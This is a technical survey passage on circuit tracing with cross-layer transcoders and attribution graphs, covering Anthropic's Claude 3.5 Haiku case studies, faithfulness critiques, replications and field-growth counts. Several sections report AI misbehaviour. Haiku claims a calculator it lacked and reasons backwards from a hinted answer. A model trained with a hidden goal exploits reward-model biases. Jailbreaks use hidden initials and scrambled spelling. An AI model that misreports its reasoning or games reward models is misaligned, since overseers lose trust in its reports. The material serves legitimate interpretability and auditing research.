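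Suppose a feature at an earlier word has an activation of 3 and affects a feature at the last token through two attention heads. The first head gives the earlier word an attention weight of 0.5, and the source feature's direction, after passing through the head's output matrices, has an overlap of 0.4 with the direction that the target feature reads. The second head has an attention weight of 0.25 and an overlap of 0.8. Each head adds 0.2 to the virtual weight, so the virtual weight is 0.4 and the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the target's only other inputs are 0.9 from a second feature and −0.3 from an error term, its score is 1.8. This is above its threshold of 1, so the target is active at 1.8, the sum of the three edges.

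The error nodes have no incoming edges because the method does not explain them. One backward pass, starting from the direction that a target reads, gives all the edges into that target, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

### Pruning

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output over every path, direct or indirect. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled edges, the total influence between nodes is

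$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose that an output token receives 0.75 of its input from feature P and 0.25 from feature Q, and that P receives 0.4 of its own input from Q. Then Q has an influence of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, more than twice its direct effect. Because the method uses absolute values, this score measures how strongly a node affects the output but not whether it raises or lowers the answer.

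The default settings keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. The graph typically loses about nine tenths of its nodes and all but one in 500 of its edges, while the share of behaviour it explains falls by about 20 per cent. For another invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, the trade-off looked like this:

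| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, that don't come from errors or pruned nodes. The 55-node graph is much easier to read than the 236-node one, but it leaves 30 per cent of the weighted inputs unexplained. Outside researchers can now build such graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package that uses the same default thresholds and works with open models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

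### The acronym DAG

The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so it has to combine the three letters in one step.

In the raw graph, several features often do the same job. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters in this example, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them by hand into a "supernode". They found no automatic method that produced all the groups they needed, so the grouping depends on the researcher's judgement.

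After grouping, the graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information about each word to the last token, where it activates features that favour a particular letter in a particular place. The team labels these features by what they promote, such as "say D_" for a D in first place and "say _A" for an A in the middle. These activate "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the score of the right token. The word features also have direct edges to the output through attention heads alone.

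Other features are active inside acronyms or respond to an N at the start of one, which helps the model account for the letter already in the prompt. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the attention heads attend. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs miss that kind of effect, which became one of the method's main limits.

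### Checking a graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change a feature inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This is harder for a CLT feature because it writes to many layers. If the researchers added its direction at every layer while the model ran, a later addition could come on top of the model's own response to an earlier one, counting the effect twice. Instead, they compute the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the later MLP layers respond, while keeping the attention patterns frozen.

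In the acronym example, the researchers reversed the sign of every feature in one group at a time. Reversing the features for a word weakened the matching first-letter features. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicted. Reversing "say _A", a group with only one feature, had little effect on the output until they increased the change to five times the feature's original strength.

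A second test used "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65 per cent confidence. The graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" that raises the scores of sports in general, and another from Jordan's name that raises basketball and lowers football. Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but affected the other path much less, which suggests that the paths run in parallel rather than one feeding the other.

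These checks are weaker than they look. With the attention patterns frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another will almost certainly agree with the graph, because the test and the graph use the same directions and fixed weights. Only the indirect effects are real tests. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, so the effect on C is the informative result. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, changed many features at once, and often needed larger changes than switching the features off.

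The researchers also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a strong link in a graph is usually a real one in the model. They then disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap grew quickly after that, especially in the size of the changes, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A graph is therefore more trustworthy over a few layers than over the long chains that researchers most want to explain.

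### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the transcoders' fixed weights should in principle allow a map that applies to all prompts. If attention heads are left out, the virtual weight between two features at the same token is the same on every input. Ameisen and colleagues computed these weights in the 18-layer model for a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of its strongest connections were to features unrelated to games.

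They attribute this to interference, the overlap between directions that Olah and others had studied in toy models. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that never fire together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

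One remedy is to scale each weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how strongly the two features fire together:

$$V_{ij} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. This removed most of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee. It has its own faults. Some tiny weights receive high scores simply because the two features often appear together, and the method can miss a feature that works by keeping another one switched off. General maps remained difficult, and most of the team's results came from graphs of single prompts.

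### Per-layer transcoders and raw neurons

A CLT takes more compute per feature than a separate transcoder for each layer, so using one needs a justification. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features. The path lengths below come from an analogy about capital cities, and the scores come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

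| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The replacement score, which is stricter than the completeness score, measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the input tokens rather than to errors. An unexplained step near the output lowers it more than a partial gap elsewhere. The difference between 0.61 and 0.37 is large because errors can enter at more points in a longer chain.

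The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows why CLT graphs have shorter paths. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path in which every feature represents Copenhagen. The CLT reduces these to features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also has Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph omits this interaction, so it is wrong if the original model works that way. With equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, and the team expected per-layer transcoders to yield useful results too.

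Raw neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder in these tests, even after the researchers discarded weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, have since made the gap look smaller. They studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features copy a single neuron, reading and writing almost the same directions. In the later layers, such features made up about half or more of all feature activations. When they kept only the strongest neurons in each layer and trained one linear correction to the output, the resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than transcoders did. Without the correction, they reproduced the poor result Ameisen and colleagues had reported.

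Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately and were better at representing rare, specific things. The best transcoder feature fired on the phrase for 75.6 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but not at weaker ones. The choice between neurons and transcoders therefore depends on the layer and the question. The case for transcoders is strongest in early layers, where few features copy neurons.

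### Why an exact match does not prove the mechanism

The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model on its prompt, however poor the CLT is, because error terms make up the difference. If the CLT had no features at all, the error terms would equal the full outputs of the MLP layers, and the outputs would still match perfectly even though the graph would explain nothing.

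Even if its errors are small, the replacement model might not compute its output the way the original does, because different computations can agree at one point. The functions $x^2$, $3x$ and $6x - 9$ all equal 9 at $x = 3$, so that value alone cannot show which function produced it. At $x = 4$ they equal 16, 12 and 15. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation that agrees with the original near one input and may diverge from it further away. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how far the two models share the same internal steps, and they judge it by whether both respond alike to a disturbance.

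Transcoders introduced this problem. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that he and others had underestimated how much the switch from autoencoders to transcoders changed. An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, and a readable, accurate description is useful even if the model never computes in those terms. A transcoder is meant to represent how the model gets from input to output, and it can be wrong about that even when its output is right.

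Olah's example is a layer that computes absolute values. It has two neurons for each input number, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and a transcoder trained on it usually finds the same two features per number. Olah then repeated one input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that input, because the sparsity penalty favours memorising it with one active feature over computing it with three. The original layer treats this input like any other, and its first output depends only on the first number. But a researcher reading the transcoder would conclude that the first output also depends on the second and third.

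To fix this, Olah suggests also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly off. Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison with real transcoders and found that only the features that copy neurons agreed well with the original layer. The remaining features also varied more between training runs. These results are a serious concern for anyone who treats those features as parts of the model, though the comparison is imperfect because superposition itself probably blurs the Jacobian.

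Another weakness of CLTs is that they can skip steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network with a known two-step algorithm. The network's first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A trained CLT reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

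The sparsity loss encourages a CLT to move later computation into early features. When an already active feature writes to another layer, the penalty rises only a little, because it uses the length of all the feature's output directions joined together. Two directions of length 1 give a joint length of about 1.41, not 2, and the tanh flattens the difference further. Activating a new feature in the later layer raises the penalty more. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. This is what one would expect if the CLT were moving computation into early features, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2 small.

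## What circuit tracing found and what it misses, 2025

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced many prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported cases in which the resulting graphs made sense. They labelled and grouped the features in each graph, then ran tests on Haiku itself, giving most weight to changes in Haiku's output.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

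The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that lead the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features feed a third group, which promotes the word "Austin". Direct edges also run from the Dallas features to "Austin", skipping the state.

The researchers then set whole groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features, left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and led Haiku to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

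The researchers found stronger evidence by swapping features between prompts. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer. Swapping in features for places that aren't US states required stronger activation, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into this circuit.

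### A rhyme chosen in advance

When the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku follows it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because language models write one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Features for words that rhyme with "it" were active there, and they activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features in turn fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they promoted features that are active before comparisons. So the planned ending influenced the words before it.

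When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". Steering at any other token had no effect on the last word. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Haiku originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

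The team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the dictionary lacked features for some words or Haiku doesn't always plan. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for planning in their own study of rhyme. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect which word it writes. The rabbit example meets both conditions.

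### Known and unknown names

Outside the chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a guess, since no well-known athlete has that name. In a chat, it responds with an apology for being unable to find a record of him.

In the graph for the apology, sports features push Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features normally fire when the assistant says that it lacks information. They receive input from features that fire in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features further. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the Jordan features activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

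When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

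The circuit also offers an explanation for a hallucination. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and Haiku declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, one of the report's authors. Haiku therefore seems to judge whether it can answer partly by whether the name is familiar, even though it can recognize a researcher's name without being able to name one of their papers.

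### Sums, languages, written reasoning and a hidden goal

To add 36 and 59, Haiku runs two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. In the other, a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The feature for 6 and 9 also fires in unrelated text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

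The team also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs shared many features, and the researchers could change the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, but they had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal strength. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. English has an advantage, because the shared features for "large" act more strongly on the English word than on its translations.

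Haiku's written reasoning sometimes failed to match its computation. Haiku did calculate the square root of 0.64, but it can't calculate the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had done so with a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another version, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph traced this value to the 4 and the 5, so Haiku had worked backwards from the suggestion. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to match. The researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find, so this was easier than a real audit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected sentences in written reasoning to look for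 such mismatches.

The last case was a model that Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained to have a hidden goal. It tried to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting biases described in its training documents. The training also penalised it for mentioning the biases. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but on only one of the same questions without the chat format. Reward models supposedly favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the chance of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Another behaviour, recommending chocolate in recipes, depended mostly on paths that bypassed these features. The researchers already knew the goal, and the training documents stated it explicitly. They left open whether the method would find a subtler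 one.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When a graph worked, someone with practice could often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though validating it took longer.

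Ameisen and colleagues gave concrete examples of how the method fails:

- The graphs leave out how attention patterns form. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph has a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model looked at that word.
- Error nodes can hide everything. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the request were errors, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.
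- Only active features appear in a graph. To explain the Jordan answer, the researchers needed the "can't answer" features, which were off or weak, and they found them by comparing the prompt with the one about Batkin.
- Features are often too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made this worse.
- Graphs remain complicated even after pruning, so every published story simplifies what the graph contains.

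They also listed interference between weights and the risk that a transcoder computes its output differently from the model.

Leaving out attention can also distort an intervention. In one case, a user hid a dangerous word in the initials of four other words. Haiku spelled the word out and began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. The graph suggested that features for new sentences helped trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off with the attention patterns frozen, Haiku still refused, but more directly. When they let the attention patterns change, it continued to comply.

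Lindsey and colleagues warned that if a safety audit found nothing wrong, that would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the method might well have missed a problem.

### The open-source release and replications

Researchers outside Anthropic could not run these experiments on Haiku. On 29 May 2025 the company released the circuit-tracer package for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits two of the company's research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with developing it. Decode Research added an interface on its website Neuronpedia, where people could make graphs without their own computing equipment. Users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published their joint replications.

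The joint team reproduced many of the original findings in much smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, again alongside a shortcut. Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark where a clause ends, and it uses them to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Changing these features altered how the model continued the sentence. Other results were hard to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the actual rhyme. The team could not tell whether the models work this way or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several.

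They also found that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure into separate features. Kantamneni and Tegmark had presented evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the rotations in Nanda and colleagues' small network. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. A graph for a single sum, such as 57 + 39, also doesn't show how a model adds numbers in general.

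Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a similar observation when it tested the method on a circuit that researchers already understood. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones for any start year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and the resulting replacement model matched GPT-2's tokens 59 per cent of the time.

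The transcoder found relevant features without the careful experiments of the earlier study, but these features were less tidy than the neurons. The most influential feature for one likely answer, 18, mainly promoted numbers above 60 and largely ignored the start date. Another contributed only when the start date was exactly 1711, so it looked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, fired before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and suggested that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

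### Tracing attention

In July 2025 Anthropic's team addressed the largest gap in its graphs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain why a head attends to one position from another by writing both residual-stream vectors as sums of features. The head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, before scaling and softmax, then becomes a sum over pairs:

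$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\,\big(v_m W_Q W_K^\top v_n^\top\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_m$ is the strength of feature $m$ and $v_m$ is its direction. If a feature at the current token has strength 2, a feature at the earlier token has strength 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Researchers can rank the pairs by size to see which ones contributed most to the head's score.

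Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge in the graph. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with that distance. The team therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that effects through the MLP layers are nonlinear, whereas with transcoders they were linear.

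For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and guessed common aunt names. They had to change 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensate.

The method also helped explain how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that Haiku copied the letter "B". The new graph showed heads attending to "correct answer" features on the option 1945. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer. Error nodes hid how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct, so the study stopped at much the same point as the 2023 work on Chinchilla.

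Haiku appeared to answer whether a banana is yellow without working out the banana's colour and comparing it with the one in the question, which Kamath and colleagues had not expected. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits it, and another set does so when it doesn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded in the same way when Haiku was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. Positions in the text compete for a head's attention, but the researchers still could not automatically find the features that stop a head from attending elsewhere.

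### A count on a curve

The most detailed test of the new tools examined a simple skill: breaking lines in fixed-width text. Much of the text on the internet has lines of fixed width, and language models learn to break them in the right place. Suppose the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, ending in "also called". Counting the space before it, the word "tin" brings the line to 46 characters and fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

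Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found ten features in Haiku that track the length of the current line. Each responds to a range of lengths, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at once. The researchers then averaged Haiku's activations at each length from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve in the residual stream, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The ten feature directions sit close to this curve, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation.

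The curve makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. On a simplified circle where each character adds 2 degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. An attention head that rotates the count by 16 degrees lines the two up, giving a cosine of 1. At a count of 20 and the same width, the cosine is only 0.72. The same rotation lines up a count of 72 with a width of 80, so the head detects when eight characters remain at any width. If the model stored both numbers along a straight line, their product would simply grow as either one grew. Counts of 41 and 42 are almost indistinguishable on this circle, but the extra dimensions of the real curve help to separate them.

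Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that work this way. Before the rotation, the directions for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Haiku needs several such heads with different offsets, because one head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. In late layers, the space left and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

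The interventions supported this account. Removing the dimensions that hold the count substantially worsened Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line.

The attribution graph alone shows many separate features and edges where one rotation would be enough, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The graph was still useful. Before using it, they had tried probes and patching and made little progress because they had trained their probes to look for the wrong quantities. The geometric description took researchers a lot of time, and it depends on knowing which variable to plot, which is easy for a character count and much harder for an idea such as harm.

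*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a later paper, compares open models and reports that size alone does not determine how well they place line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on line breaking and another to follow an idealised helix of counts. The first copy missed the right place by 4.6 characters on average and the second by 7.3, so training on the task worked better than training towards the idealised curve.

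### Tests of faithfulness in 2026

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to turn each graph into a circuit. Researchers continued to dispute whether such graphs describe the mechanisms of the original models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the Dallas graph primarily explains the transcoder, not Haiku.

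The objection applies more strongly to whole graphs than to the California swap. The swap changed Haiku itself, so it is good evidence that Haiku uses something like a representation of the state, but the swap doesn't establish that each feature and edge in the graph corresponds to a separate part of Haiku.

*DifFRACT* (2026) tests individual connections in FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. For each pair of features, it switches off the earlier one in the original model and compares the change in the later one with the influence the graph predicts. For at least one type of layer, the agreement was comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model, though the two tests differ somewhat. The 86 target features all came from the paper's own case studies, so they may be easier to trace than a random sample.

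## How the field grew between 2021 and 2025, and why

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Seventeen were on its own team, which had hired ten people in 2023. In December 2025 a mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next one. The job and attendance figures measure different things, since many of the 600 were presumably students or worked mainly on something else. Counts of the field's papers are just as hard to compare.

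### Four counts

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked topics across 80,814 papers accepted by five conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2017 to 2025, using keywords from the titles and, where available, the authors' own keyword lists. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". The organisers of the field's workshop, which met at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026, counted its submissions. The fourth count is broader and covers AI safety. It comes from a project that used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019.

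| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with the keyword, five conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
| All accepted papers, same conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | – |
| Share with the keyword | – | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.51% | – |
| Publications in Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | – |
| Submissions to the workshop | – | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| AI safety papers, three conferences | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 (without NeurIPS) |

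Accepted papers with the keyword increased 7.7-fold from 2023 to 2025, while all accepted papers increased 1.6-fold. If the keyword's share had stayed at its 2023 level, the five conferences would have accepted about 21 such papers in 2025 instead of 100. The 7.7-fold figure is uncertain because only 13 papers had the keyword in 2023, and five more that year would have reduced it to 5.6-fold. The field was still small in 2025, when about one accepted paper in 200 had the keyword.

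Of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 657 were mainly about interpretability, making it the largest of 17 subject groups. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest group until 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Only 114 of the safety papers date from before 2023, so at least 543 of the interpretability papers are from 2023 or later.

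### Why the counts disagree

The keyword search found 140 papers at five conferences over three years, while the safety project found several times as many at three conferences. The extra year, 2026, explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from the selection criteria. A keyword search misses papers that study a model's internal workings without using the word "mechanistic", a problem Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call exclusion. It can also return irrelevant papers, a problem they call broadness, because biologists, physicists and engineers also write about mechanisms. Their search of PubMed, a medical database, mostly returned papers such as one that combines machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour.

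Small changes to a search can also affect the count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 24 papers with the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" when they searched Web of Science in April 2025. The yearly figures they report elsewhere for the same phrase total 35 for 2022 to 2024 alone. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do not explain the difference.

Papers that never went to a conference or journal are missing from all four counts. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most research by the mechanistic interpretability community appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Some people who worried about AI risk argued against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Anthropic put its main papers on sparse autoencoders on its own website. The conference counts therefore understate the amount of research in the early years, and some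 of the growth after 2023 came from a change in where people published.

The safety project used a language model, which doesn't depend on exact wording, to sort papers into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. But a paper that explains a model's internals could fall into either of the first two, and the project's team acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The workshop's figures include rejected papers.

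These counts are all incomplete, but they show that the field grew quickly from 2023 on and remained much smaller than explainable AI as a whole. Web of Science listed 1,963 publications on explainable artificial intelligence for 2024, 85 times as many as for mechanistic interpretability.

### Revival or first expansion

The surge of 2024 and 2025 is sometimes called a revival, but that would require the number of papers to have risen and fallen before rising again. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, some other topics have risen and fallen without a second rise. Neural machine translation peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 CVPR papers in 2023 and then declined.

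Mechanistic interpretability has no such peak. By Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria, the keyword entered their data in 2022 or later, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only isolated publications between 2010 and 2022.

Interest may have peaked earlier under other names, since people have been looking inside neural networks for decades. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) go back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network's neurons can learn to encode interpretable features of concepts. In the 1990s, other researchers extracted simple automata (machines that step between a fixed set of states) from recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Barez and colleagues compare this to circuit discovery in language models. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked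 quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line length along a curve. Work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019.

Broader counts suggest that interest did not collapse after 2019. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any subject area that existed throughout that period. The count includes studies of models' behaviour as well as their internals. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the broader label "interpretability" was already present before 2020 and later peaked at 4.4 times its 2022 level.

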